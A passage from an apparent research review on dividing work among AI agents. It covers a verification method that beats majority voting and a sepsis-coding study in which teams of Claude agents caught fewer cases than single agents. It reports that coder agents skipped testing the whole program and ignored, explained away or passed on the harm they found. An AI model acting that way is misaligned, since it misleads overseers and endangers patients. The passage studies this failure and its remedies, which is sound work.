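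The idea is that confirming a particular error is easier than finding one. Nie and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b, which they chose because it could not reliably solve the problems. They compared OSVerify with a vote among 16 verdicts from the same model, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. The table shows the share of invalid solutions each method rejected.

| Problems | Vote | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
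|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Research-level | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Compared with the vote, OSVerify would reduce the number of invalid solutions experts have to read by 46% on average, and the trained validator would reduce it by 57%. If 1 in 100 research-level solutions is valid, an expert would read about 68 solutions for each valid one with the vote, and about 40 with the trained validator. OSVerify also did better than voting with the same amount of compute. Taking more votes from one model helps only up to a point, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

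The validator practised only judging, so these results are some of the best evidence for including judge-only members in a team. But Nie and colleagues didn't train another copy to solve problems and try it as the validator, so practice at the task might have helped as much. They also chose the rejection thresholds using the test problems, which probably makes every method look somewhat better than it would on new problems.

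### Who is responsible for the whole

Dividing the work creates a risk that nobody checks the finished product. In the sepsis study, Srinivasan and colleagues found that this was the main reason the teams did worse than single agents. Coders were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

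Across five Claude models, programs written by single agents caught about 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than those written by teams. The difference fell to 4 points after accounting for whether anyone had tested the complete program, found harm and tried to fix it. The gap was 59 points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, but about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so a model's gap on one task did not reliably predict its gap on the other.

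In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. Telling every coder that safety was their personal responsibility did not reliably work, nor did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

The safety lead worked by making the team more likely to test the program and fix the problems it found. The document barely changed how often anyone tested the program, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the work. On the news task, differences in testing and fixing explained less of the gap, so diffusion of responsibility may not be the only cause there.

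The safety lead was one of the coders, so it also performed the task. In a third set of tasks, writing proposals for consulting clients, the researchers gave a similar role to an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command. With Claude Opus 4.1, this made the proposals score higher on ethics than a single agent's. Clear responsibility and the authority to act may therefore matter more than whether the overseer also does the work. But the study didn't vary these factors separately, and it tested only Claude models.

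These agents were building things, not overseeing other systems, but a team of overseers could easily have the same problem. If each one checks only one part or one kind of fault, they can all approve a system that fails as a whole. Making one overseer responsible for testing the complete system would be a simple precaution.
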